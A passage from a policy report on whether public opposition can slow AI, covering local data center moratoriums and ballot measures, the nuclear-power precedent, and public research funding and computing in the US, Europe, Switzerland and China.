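Still, blocking a federal override of state laws preserves only what the states have passed, which for frontier developers is mostly disclosure requirements. It also does not protect state legislators from other kinds of pressure. Colorado replaced its law while the Justice Department was suing, and Utah's bill died after the White House objected. In both states, opponents of regulation got much of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

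The midterms may make such pressure less effective. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Utah remains Republican, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, this time as a state senator. Lawmakers there are considering mandatory audits and how to keep auditors honest when companies choose and pay them. If Utah passes a bill with audits despite the White House's opposition, it will go further than SB 53, because California's legislators gave up on requiring them.

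## Local consent to data centers

Most state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish documents. Local governments can act more directly by refusing a company permission to build a data center. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums, or temporary bans, on data centers before the November election (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). Whether such refusals slow AI depends on how easily the company can build elsewhere and whether it had enough electricity and chips to use the site.

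### The permissions a data center needs

A builder needs several things from public bodies and regulated utilities, and residents have far more influence over some of them than others.

| What the builder needs | Who can refuse | How residents can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site approval | City council or township trustees, advised by a planning commission | Hearings, referendums, charter amendments, recalls |
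| Grid connection | Electric utility, under state rules | Mostly through the governor and state regulators |
| Water and sewer service | City council or water district | Council meetings, though a district may have no right to refuse |
| Electricity rates | State utility commission | Comments, hearings and appeals |
| Tax exemptions | City, county or state government | Hearings, elections and sometimes referendums |

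Developers usually start by seeking land, and have offered landowners as much as $125,000 an acre, according to Tech Policy Press. The zoning code then determines how much say officials have over the project. If the code lists data centers as a permitted use, a developer who meets the general rules can expect approval, but if it lists them as a conditional use, officials can judge each project separately. In September 2025, Jerome Township, Ohio, paused new data centers for nine months, and one trustee wanted to make them a conditional use during that time, according to WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025).

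A planning commission may also review the site plan. In January 2026 the commission in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a vote on a $4 billion Amazon data center because the application lacked details about water and wildlife. WVXU's *Wilmington planning commission tables vote on $4B Amazon data center* (2026) reports that the project's representatives answered some questions with "That's all proprietary information".

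Residents have less influence over the grid connection, because they don't elect the utility's managers. Near Trenton, Ohio, Amazon proposed an 18-building data center that would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon told residents it would pay for the substations and power lines that directly served the site, according to WVXU's *An Amazon 'science fair' and quashed legislation* (2026).

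The local water district could not have stopped the Trenton project, since it has to serve any development in its area. Amazon said the center would use at most 21 million gallons a year and would need water for cooling only 3% of the time. That averages about 58,000 gallons a day, but if nearly all of it went to cooling on the 11 hottest days, the center would use about 1.9 million gallons on each of them, almost half of the treatment plant's spare capacity of 4 million gallons a day. In Wilmington, the city supplies the water, and its leaders can refuse to supply it. They have been considering an agreement to reserve 613,500 gallons a day for Amazon for 20 years, according to WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*.

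State utility commissions decide how much of the cost of new power lines and plants each type of customer pays. Signal Ohio cites an estimate that 37 projects in the state added $1.3 billion to costs that utilities pass on to their customers. Amazon claims, in a study it published, that its data centers lower prices because a huge new customer helps pay for the existing network. Both effects are possible, and a household's bill depends on which is larger and how the commission divides the costs.

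Local governments often give up tax revenue to attract a project. Trenton granted Prologis, a property developer, a 75% tax exemption for 15 years on the buildings of a separate 250-megawatt data center. WVXU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports that the city and its schools would receive about $1.3 million a year during that time and $4.9 million a year afterwards. If the property's value stays the same, they are giving up about $53 million for a promised 120 jobs. Mayor Ryan Perry defended the exemption by saying the business wouldn't come without it. This is the kind of argument Lindblom described, but the mayor made it publicly, to residents who could challenge it.

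Prologis raised its promised payroll from $5 million to $9 million a year after residents and officials complained that the pay was too low. The concession is small, but it is an unusually clear example of a company changing a plan already on record.

### How much opponents have blocked or delayed

The most widely quoted statistics come from Data Center Watch, which has tracked local disputes since 2023. It is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm (PYMNTS, *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*). Its researchers add up the value of projects they believe local opposition has blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls that quarter the worst on record for developers. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and *$98 Billion in Data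 Centers Blocked in Single Quarter* gives those for the second quarter of 2025.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98bn |
| All of 2025 | | about $156bn |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130bn |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68bn |

These totals do not separate blocked projects from delayed ones. The Tom's Hardware headline says opponents "blocked" 45 projects, while the article's first sentence says "blocked or delayed". A $4 billion project would add the same amount to the total whether a postponed vote delayed it by two months or its developer abandoned it.

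It can also be hard to tell what stopped a project. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, that the developer Natelli Investments withdrew after protests and petitions. Natelli blamed delays caused by changes to the zoning ordinance. Local opposition may have led to those changes, but a developer with weak finances or no customer could give the same explanation. According to Data Center Watch's report, regulatory compliance, utility capacity and an old electrical grid also hold projects back.

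A few enormous projects can dominate the totals. The average project in the table was worth $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.5 billion a year later. In Missouri, the cloud company Nebius has proposed a campus worth up to $150.6 billion over 20 years, according to KCUR's *Independence to vote on $6 billion tax break* (2026). If opponents had delayed that campus for a month in early 2026, the quarter's record total could have more than doubled.

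The fall from $130 billion to $68 billion is weak evidence that opposition is fading, because developers may have started avoiding hostile towns, or fewer large projects may have come up for a decision. The number of opposition groups did level off, rising only from 833 at the end of March to 843 in the second-quarter figures, after more than doubling in the first quarter.

### The ballot measures of November 3

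The figure of 40 wins for data center limits in 41 local measures comes from National Law Review, which covered ten states. Other counts differ slightly. A Common Dreams article on Alaska Native News gives 43 out of 44, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that found 44 approved restrictions. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a website that listed 45 measures in all. The counts probably differ because the trackers used different definitions of a separate measure, since Wilmington alone held four referendums on rezoning neighboring parcels.

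The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large projects proceed.

All of these were local votes, and many of the measures were not bans. Capital B overstates the results when it says voters elsewhere banned construction or halted every planned facility. Some towns adopted moratoriums as short as 180 days. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The village of Perry, Ohio, requires developers who want a tax break to post a bond guaranteeing the jobs and revenue they promise.

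The results also come from places where somebody cared enough to put a measure on the ballot. In an October poll, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities, a much smaller majority than most of the state's local measures received. In several of the places that voted, companies had already proposed large projects, which gave people there stronger reasons to object.

Organizers in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, had to collect signatures twice to get the limit on the ballot. They were first told that they needed 155 valid signatures, and submitted 301. Officials accepted 192 but then said that the city charter required 212. With hours left, the organizers collected another 50, of which officials accepted 37, giving them 17 more than they needed. The developer had withdrawn its zoning request by the time 77% of voters approved the limit.

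Money did little to help the industry. In Trenton, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Prologis funded a group that canvassed and advertised against a 25-megawatt cap, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). The city had promised that data centers would pay for a 30% discount on YMCA memberships and a year without the city's general property tax. The cap passed with 80% of the vote.

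Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three city commissioners over a data center for Meta, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Officials in other towns may now discourage developers from applying, to avoid being recalled themselves.

### Sunbury's 25-megawatt cap

Amazon proposed a $2 billion data center in Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people in central Ohio, with construction starting in 2028 and property tax breaks that could have lasted more than 30 years. Residents proposed a change to the city charter, and 79% of voters approved it, but much remained uncertain after the vote.

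Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that the new rule prohibits data centers with a "combined monthly demand or peak electrical load" above 25 megawatts. National Law Review explains that limits of this size allow what the public regards as an ordinary data center but exclude hyperscale campuses, the giant sites that cloud companies build. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis and is difficult to measure. Amazon's proposal near Trenton was for about 40 times as much power, so it would exceed such a limit under any method of measurement, though a smaller developer might have more room to dispute the measurement.

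A charter amendment is harder to undo than an ordinary city law because the council can't simply repeal it at its next meeting. But it applies only inside the city limits, and some earlier projects may be exempt. A builder who has obtained final approval, or in some states has done substantial work, may have a "vested right" to finish under the old rules.

Trey Dockendorf, who helped organize the campaign, argued that the Sunbury vote should stop Amazon because the city had not approved a development agreement. City manager Daryl Hennessy said in mid-November that the amendment would take effect once the county certified the results, but that lawyers were still working out what it meant for Amazon (The Columbus Focal, *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo*, 2026). Amazon said it was disappointed with the result.

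Amazon could abandon the project, shrink it to 25 megawatts, find land outside the city or claim that it is still allowed to build. Abandoning the project would count as a stop, but it would remove no computing power before 2028 at the earliest. If Amazon builds the same center in a neighboring township, Sunbury's residents will avoid the noise, but the effect on AI will be small.

The other Ohio votes have had mixed results so far:

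- In the city of Oregon, near Toledo, Vantage Data Centers said two days after the vote that its project would not go ahead as proposed, as AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) reports.
- In Trenton, Prologis says the cap does not affect the data center it has begun building. A lawyer for the campaigners replies that the company has done only site work. Ohio courts have not settled when a project of this size gains vested rights, according to WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*.
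- In Piqua, the city had already signed agreements for Meta's $1 billion data center, and officials did not know whether the new ban would affect it.
- In Wilmington, voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres near Amazon's site, but the Amazon project itself is still moving forward.

Companies can also sue. In June the developer Thor Equities sued Urbana over a moratorium and zoning changes that blocked its data center. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle and let it build, and that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the suit. The city council has postponed its decision three times. A small city might reasonably settle when facing that risk, even if its lawyers think it would probably win.

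### Statewide bans and pauses

A statewide ban would be much harder to escape than a local one because it would close off many alternative sites at once. Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a statewide ban. Its legislature passed a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it (Stark 2026, *Data Center Pushback Hit Record Levels in Early 2026, Report Says*). Maine towns then acted on their own, and in November the state had more local ballot measures on data centers than any state except Ohio. Sabattus, for example, voted two to one to pause larger projects until May 2027.

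Maine's attempt failed, but New York now has a one-year pause on permits for large data centers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott's reversal before the election included a pause on new grid connections and an audit of projects, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Even if Texas enforces the pause strictly, it may have little effect on a company that has its own power plant. The moratorium that Hinojosa promised would be a much better test of whether public opinion can constrain AI companies.

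Ohio could follow. Conserve Ohio aims to put a state constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would prohibit data centers above 25 megawatts (Evans, 2026, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*). The incoming governor, Amy Acton, has said she supports a statewide moratorium until legislators agree on safeguards.

Many local governments have restricted data centers before anyone proposed one. Independence County, Arkansas, banned them through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although no company had applied to build one. The council in Federal Way, Washington, passed a one-year moratorium after residents worried that a planned warehouse might become a data center. Tacoma Daily Index's *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes the council president saying that nobody had shown any interest in building one there. Such bans don't block any current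 proposal, but each one reduces the number of places where AI companies can build when another town refuses them.

### Does any of this slow AI?

A data center project's value can cover decades, so comparing it with one year of spending could overstate how much construction opponents disrupted. Data Center Watch's $130 billion is almost a fifth of the roughly $725 billion that the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026, but the two figures may cover very different periods. For example, Nebius's $150.6 billion campus in Missouri equals 21% of that planned spending, but it would average about $7.5 billion a year over its 20 years, or only 1%.

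Electrical capacity is a better measure, though the figures are rough. Planned projects totaling at least 10 gigawatts were in places affected by the November votes, according to ПРАЙМ's *Планы Amazon построить дата-центры в Огайо оказались под угрозой, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the Financial Times' *Amazon's $17bn Ohio AI data centre bet threatened by voter backlash* (2026). The total includes 1.8 gigawatts at three Amazon sites in Ohio, which would cost $17 billion, excluding chips.

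Developers had planned to complete as much as 12 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States in 2026, but by April they had broken ground on only about a third of the projects, according to KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026). If those projects were of average size, builders were working on about 4 gigawatts for completion that year, less than half the capacity that the votes affected.

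The 10 gigawatts is best treated as the most the votes could have blocked, because that capacity would have opened over several years and some of the projects may have vested rights.

At Amazon's cost of $9.4 billion per gigawatt without chips, the record quarter's $130 billion would represent roughly 14 gigawatts. If the project values include chips and other equipment, and these make up 65% of the total, as in Google's infrastructure spending, it would represent only about 5 gigawatts.

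Even a blocked gigawatt may not reduce the amount of computing power a developer gets. In simplified form:

Capacity built = the smallest of approved sites, available power and available chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has approved sites for 5 gigawatts of data centers, power for 4 and chips for 3, so it can build 3. If voters block 1 gigawatt of sites, it can still build 3, because it has chips for only 3. If they block another 1.5, it has sites for only 2.5. Voters have then blocked 2.5 gigawatts of sites but reduced what the company can build by only 0.5. In reality, power is tied to particular places, so a company that loses a site may also lose a grid connection.

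In 2026 many developers seemed to be short of power and equipment. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centers due to open that year would be late. The firm blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment, but its estimate does not show how much each contributed. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by Introl, a company in the industry, puts the wait for large transformers at 128 to 144 weeks. If a builder can order a transformer during a one-year moratorium, the moratorium might not delay the opening at all.

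Local refusals are more likely to matter later in the decade. Most of the sites that voters rejected in November were for future construction, and WVXU expects projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned. If power equipment and chips become easier to get while fewer towns are willing to host data centers, sites could become the scarcest of the three.

### Ways around a refusal

A developer's easiest response to a local cap is to build nearby. Amazon's land near Trenton lies in two townships, and in September the city withdrew its request to annex it. *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center* (Halloran, 2026) reports that Amazon might deal with the townships instead, one of which does not control its own zoning. The neighbors who voted for the cap could then still live near the data center, while the city collects less tax from it.

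Companies can also use sites they already have. Like Peters, National Law Review predicts that existing sites will gain value as new ones become scarce. It adds that their owners may be able to charge higher rents, which would hurt newcomers without sites of their own.

Building a private power plant avoids the wait for a grid connection but gives neighbors another reason to object. The Upper Sandusky proposal included a 150-megawatt gas plant next to the data center. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 site has drawn protests over 59 gas turbines that, according to Tom's Hardware, had no permits. A company that generates its own power also needs an air pollution permit from another set of officials.

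Moving to another state is slower, since the company has to find land, power and a willing community again. OpenAI and its partners have also planned data centers in the Gulf, including a one-gigawatt center in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and their residents cannot put a cap on the ballot. But the announcement came well before the biggest wave of American refusals, so it is poor evidence that opponents drove the project abroad. Exporting advanced American chips there also requires US government approval, and the war with Iran has probably made the region look riskier to investors.

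Stark reports that some in the industry suggest spreading computing across smaller data centers connected by fiber. This could satisfy a 25-megawatt cap, but a gigawatt of computing would need at least 40 such sites, and each would need local approval.

### The nuclear precedent

Opponents of data centers can point to nuclear power as an industry that lost public consent and stopped growing. American utilities ordered many reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They canceled nearly all of those ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades.

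Public opposition was only part of the reason utilities canceled nuclear plants. They had already canceled dozens before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The oil crisis of 1973 had slowed the growth of electricity demand, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. High interest rates and long construction times made the remaining ones far more expensive.

Opposition and cost also reinforced each other. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest for a half-built reactor. A lawsuit or new safety rule that delays completion by a year would add $200 million in interest, plus the cost of any redesign. Some of the costs that led utilities to cancel reactors therefore came from opponents and from regulators responding to public fear, so nobody can neatly separate the effects of opposition and cost.

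The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the clearest case of a local government stopping a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate residents safely in an accident, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The utility finished the plant anyway, at a cost of more than $5 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially. The county could stop the plant without authority over nuclear safety because the utility could not easily replace the county's help in an evacuation.

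Utilities finished most of the reactors already under construction through the 1980s, and American nuclear generation more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. In 1985, rising output still hid the fact that new orders had stopped long before. Data centers take less time to build, but the completion of approved projects could also hide the effect of new refusals.

AI companies are in a stronger position than the utilities were in two respects. A utility had to build within reach of its customers, whereas a developer can train a model in another state or country. Demand was also weakening when utilities canceled their reactors, while Microsoft says it still has more customers than it can serve. If investors lose faith in AI and companies abandon half their projects, opponents will be able to claim credit for cancellations caused mostly by the loss of financing.

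### Bills, water and noise

People who oppose data centers mostly talk about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy. Todd Barstow, who lives near Amazon's Wilmington site, told WCPO that his fight "isn't necessarily against data centers themselves" and that location was the real issue. At Amazon's open house in Trenton, Joe Deaton said he would not object to a warehouse.

These complaints may leave out some worries about AI. Zoning hearings deal with land and traffic, so a resident who fears superhuman AI has good reason to talk about noise instead. According to Signal Ohio, the industry says that wider anxiety about AI has intensified the backlash. Nuclear power offers a legal parallel. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new reactors because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than radiation safety, which only the federal government could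 regulate.

A local ban can limit a developer even if no one has decided that AGI is dangerous or arriving too fast. Voters who only want lower bills can prevent a company from training a larger model if it has nowhere else to put the chips. Since their opposition isn't about AGI, it may disappear if the company meets their demands.

Perry, the Ohio village that now requires bonds, has been next to a nuclear power plant since the 1980s. The plant brought hundreds of well-paid jobs and enough tax revenue for an Olympic-size school pool, according to *Η μοναδική πόλη που κατάφερε να βάλει τα data centers να πληρώσουν*, an article about the village's campaign on the Greek news site iefimerida. John Nicely, who led the campaign, considers the plant's owner a good partner and wants data center companies to behave the same way or leave.

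OpenAI seems to have understood this. Two days after the election, it promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need, and to introduce new plans to protect the environment. If it keeps the promise, voters will have placed a real condition on development by making its computing power more expensive. But satisfying more neighbors will also allow it to build more data centers.

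## Public research money and public computing

Opponents of a data center can refuse it land or water. During AI's first decades, governments could more simply stop work they disliked by cutting its funding, because universities did much of the research and public agencies covered most of the cost.

A government that pays for research can steer it by choosing the topics, for example by offering grants for medical AI and none for surveillance. It can also attach conditions, such as requiring researchers to publish their data. Its grants help train doctoral students who later work in universities and companies. It can also build public computers and models so researchers don't have to depend on private suppliers. Topics and conditions affect only the people who take the money, so they matter less when researchers can get money elsewhere.

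### When governments paid for nearly everything

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess the AI research it was funding. His report, published by the council in 1973, approved of automation for industry and computer models of the brain. It was scathing about the work between these two areas, mainly on general-purpose robots, although many researchers regarded that work as the heart of the field.

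Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten possible actions at every step has a million sequences to check after six steps and a trillion after twelve. Methods that solved toy problems therefore failed on real ones, unless programmers built in a lot of knowledge about the problem.

The council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept sizable AI groups. The historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had steered Lighthill early on, so Lighthill's report may have helped officials justify cuts they already favored.

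Before 1969, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. That year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and DARPA began to demand specific results. From 1971 to 1976 it paid several teams to build systems that understood speech. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, could recognize about 1,000 words, but DARPA declined to fund a follow-up.

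No company or charity replaced this money on a similar scale. Geoffrey Hinton, who finished a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding support in Britain and left for America. British funding recovered only in 1983, when the government launched a £350 million computing program in response to a large Japanese one. DARPA announced a program of about $1 billion the same year.

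The cuts delayed British AI research by most of a decade and moved some of it abroad. They show how much power a funder has when researchers have no other source of money. They are weaker evidence about the power of public opinion, because officials and one mathematician decided the matter, and few voters can have cared about it even though the BBC televised a debate.

### How companies took over

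Companies now build nearly all of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Companies built 87 of the list's 95 models from 2025, and universities built one on their own. Epoch chooses models based on criteria such as technical advances and citations, so a university could do useful work without appearing on the list.

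The companies also have the computers. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. It attributes the growth to the large cloud companies' data centers and to demand for training and running models. Outside researchers can't easily check the results, because developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

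Hiring is less one-sided. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 (62.75%) went to companies, 145 (31.59%) to universities and nine (1.96%) to government, according to Stanford HAI. Over the previous two years, companies' intake had risen by only eight, while universities' had grown from 79 to 145. Some of the new academics may hold short-term posts and join companies later. The small number entering government is a more serious problem for anyone who wants officials to inspect frontier models.

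### What the federal government spends

The US government publishes its AI research spending with a long delay. The figures below combine two categories from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which came out in May.

| Fiscal year | Programs mainly about AI | AI work inside other programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
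| 2024 (actual) | $2.24bn | $1.67bn | $3.91bn |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2.36bn | $1.83bn | $4.19bn |
| 2026 (president's request) | $1.83bn | $0.99bn | $2.82bn |

The last row shows only what President Trump requested, and Congress has given science more money than he requested. For 2026, he requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university computer science, and Congress gave it $8.75 billion. For 2027, he requested $3.96 billion. At that level, NSF expects to fund 7% of proposals instead of 18%, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

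The 2025 estimate of $4.19 billion is tiny beside the roughly $725 billion of capital expenditure that four companies planned for 2026. If g is the public share of the two combined:

g = public ÷ (public + private) = 4.19 ÷ (4.19 + 725) ≈ 0.6%

If the government stopped paying, the total would fall by at most 0.6% before any knock-on effects. It would fall by less if other funders replaced a fraction r of the money, and by more if every lost public dollar also led companies to spend k dollars less:

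Fall in total = g × (1 − r + k)

To reduce the total by 10% with no replacement, k would have to be more than 16. The calculation was very different for Lighthill's readers in 1973. If public money was, say, 90% of British AI funding that year and nobody replaced it, ending it would have removed 90% of the total.

The two figures in the calculation measure different things and cover different years. Research budgets pay for salaries, students and experiments, while most of the capital expenditure goes toward serving customers. The public figure is also broader than it looks, since about 30% of it belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, though it excludes the intelligence agencies. If only a tenth of the $725 billion supports research, g rises to 5.5%, which is nearly ten times as much but still too little to give the government much influence over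 how fast companies train models.

### Why a small share can still matter

Some kinds of AI work depend more on public money than the industry as a whole does. If the government supplied, for example, 60% of the money for independent safety testing, ending its support could cut that testing by up to 60%, even though the industry's total spending would hardly change.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests frontier models, shows how much a public body can achieve on a small budget. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI therefore got a frontier developer to change a product, which is more than most of the state laws have yet done. But OpenAI had good reason to want the fix, and CAISI could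 not have forced the company to act.

Trump has asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027, up from about $11 million, and 34 more staff for AI work, according to the House Science Committee. Amazon plans to spend $27 million every 65 minutes.

Basic science has the largest indirect effects, but they take the longest to appear. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in basic science. Companies have little reason to pay for discoveries that may take decades to become useful and that competitors can copy. Hinton's later career supports this. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, gave him a small program on neural networks, which were then out of fashion. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network,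 and Google soon hired all three. Nearly every frontier model today builds on that line of research.

That Canadian grant would have an enormous k in the formula, but nobody could have measured it in 2004. A government that cuts basic research now might therefore slow AI in the 2040s without affecting the models of 2027. The government also couldn't choose what to slow, since the same grant might have led to a safer design or a more dangerous one.

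### Steering by topic and condition

In a memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget, the White House (2025) told agencies to prioritize critical technologies, including AI. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The government is therefore choosing topics to support companies' work, mostly by funding research they neglect.

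Its main project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI in science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges for more than 15 agencies, none of which is about making AI safer. The challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease, running the electricity grid and designing nuclear weapon components faster.

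Much of the $5 billion will come from funding for other research. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that NSF, NASA and other agencies would supply the money, while overall federal research funding was set to fall. A biologist who wants a grant now has a good reason to include AI in the proposal, so the funding strongly influences scientists, but it pushes them toward AI.

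The administration has also tightened its conditions for research grants. Since August 2025, senior political appointees have had to review discretionary grants, and a proposed rule would let them, rather than expert reviewers, choose the recipients. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios says that the change is necessary because fewer applicants propose groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF will still judge proposals on merit. Universities that receive over $50 million a year in federal science money must certify that they protect their research from foreign governments.

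A frontier developer that takes no grants can ignore the conditions attached to them. The conditions therefore apply to the researchers best placed to study AI independently, and may lead some of them to work for a company instead.

### Public computers and public models

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's attempt to give academics computing power they can't afford. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators, and that the National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it. The money pays for services such as support staff and a single website, not for a new supercomputer.

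Much of NAIRR's computing power comes from companies. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Researchers who use NAIRR to avoid depending on the industry may therefore be using chips that the industry donated and could withdraw.

The donations are also small by the industry's standards. One cloud company, Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips, according to NSF. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the donation would provide roughly 1.4 × 10^24 operations. Researchers would need about 70 donations of this size to train one model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26.

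Genesis has better access to hardware, because the Department of Energy already owns the three fastest supercomputers on a widely used ranking from November 2025. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a much larger AI machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia and Oracle would build it with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the White House, the president's 2027 budget includes $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories.

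Congress may allocate the money differently. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the House spending bill gives nothing to the new office that was to receive the $1.2 billion. But the bill gives the department's Office of Science $1.39 billion more than Trump requested, so the laboratories may still get their machines.

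The Pentagon also wants its own AI computers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a request about as large as the whole federal AI research budget for 2025. The project received no money in earlier years, and the request depends entirely on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill.

The European Commission announced a €20 billion plan in February 2025 for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It expected private investors to provide most of the money, and companies would be among the users. Five gigafactories with chips as powerful as the H100 would have about 3% of Stanford HAI's estimate of current world AI computing capacity.

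Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public model. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, along with its training code and the details of its training data. Hospitals and government offices can run it on their own machines, and no company can withdraw it or change its terms. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

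6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

Training Apertus took about a sixteenth as many operations as the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used around 5 × 10^26 operations, 80 times as many as Apertus took, to train Grok 4, released two months before Apertus.

The other systems can be compared on the same measure, assuming that one team uses the whole machine for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed. The NAIRR estimate uses a capacity of about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10^18 operations a second), a figure that Granted AI's blog post *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* attributes to NSF.

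| System | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (actual training) | 6 × 10^24 | about 1% |
| NAIRR, all of it | 1 × 10^25 | about 2% |
| One EU gigafactory, with H100s | 3 × 10^26 | about 60% |
| Solstice, as announced | 7 × 10^26 | about 140% |

NAIRR and the Swiss system that produced Apertus could not train a frontier model. In theory, Solstice could train a 2025 frontier model, but thousands of scientists would have to give up the machine for three months, and the laboratory would need engineers whom the companies also want. If the industry's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, Solstice's share of it will also shrink by a factor of about eleven in two years unless the machine is expanded.

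A public alternative may not need to match frontier models to be useful. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that NSF and Nvidia agreed to support with $152 million in 2025, built OLMo 3.1 Think. Stanford HAI reports that the model does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful data selection. Models like this could limit what companies charge for ordinary tasks and let outsiders study how training works. There is no sign yet that such a model has led a frontier developer to train more slowly or hold back a release.

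### How China divides the cost and the control

China's government puts far more public money into AI companies, mostly through guidance funds. These are investment funds that national and local governments set up, usually with some money from state companies, banks and private investors. Quartz, summarizing Stanford's report, says the funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Private investment in China was $12.4 billion, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

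The $184 billion covers about 25 years, while the other two figures each cover one year. Spread evenly, it would be about $7.4 billion a year, or 37% of the combined Chinese total. The same calculation for the United States, using its research budget, gives about 1.4%. Both percentages are rough, since guidance funds probably spent more in recent years and include some private money. The private investment figures also leave out what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own data centers.

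Beijing sets national priorities, while cities and provinces do much of the work of finding companies to back. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, within weeks of each other. Cities competing this way for a developer have little leverage over what it trains, much like American towns that offer tax breaks for data centers.

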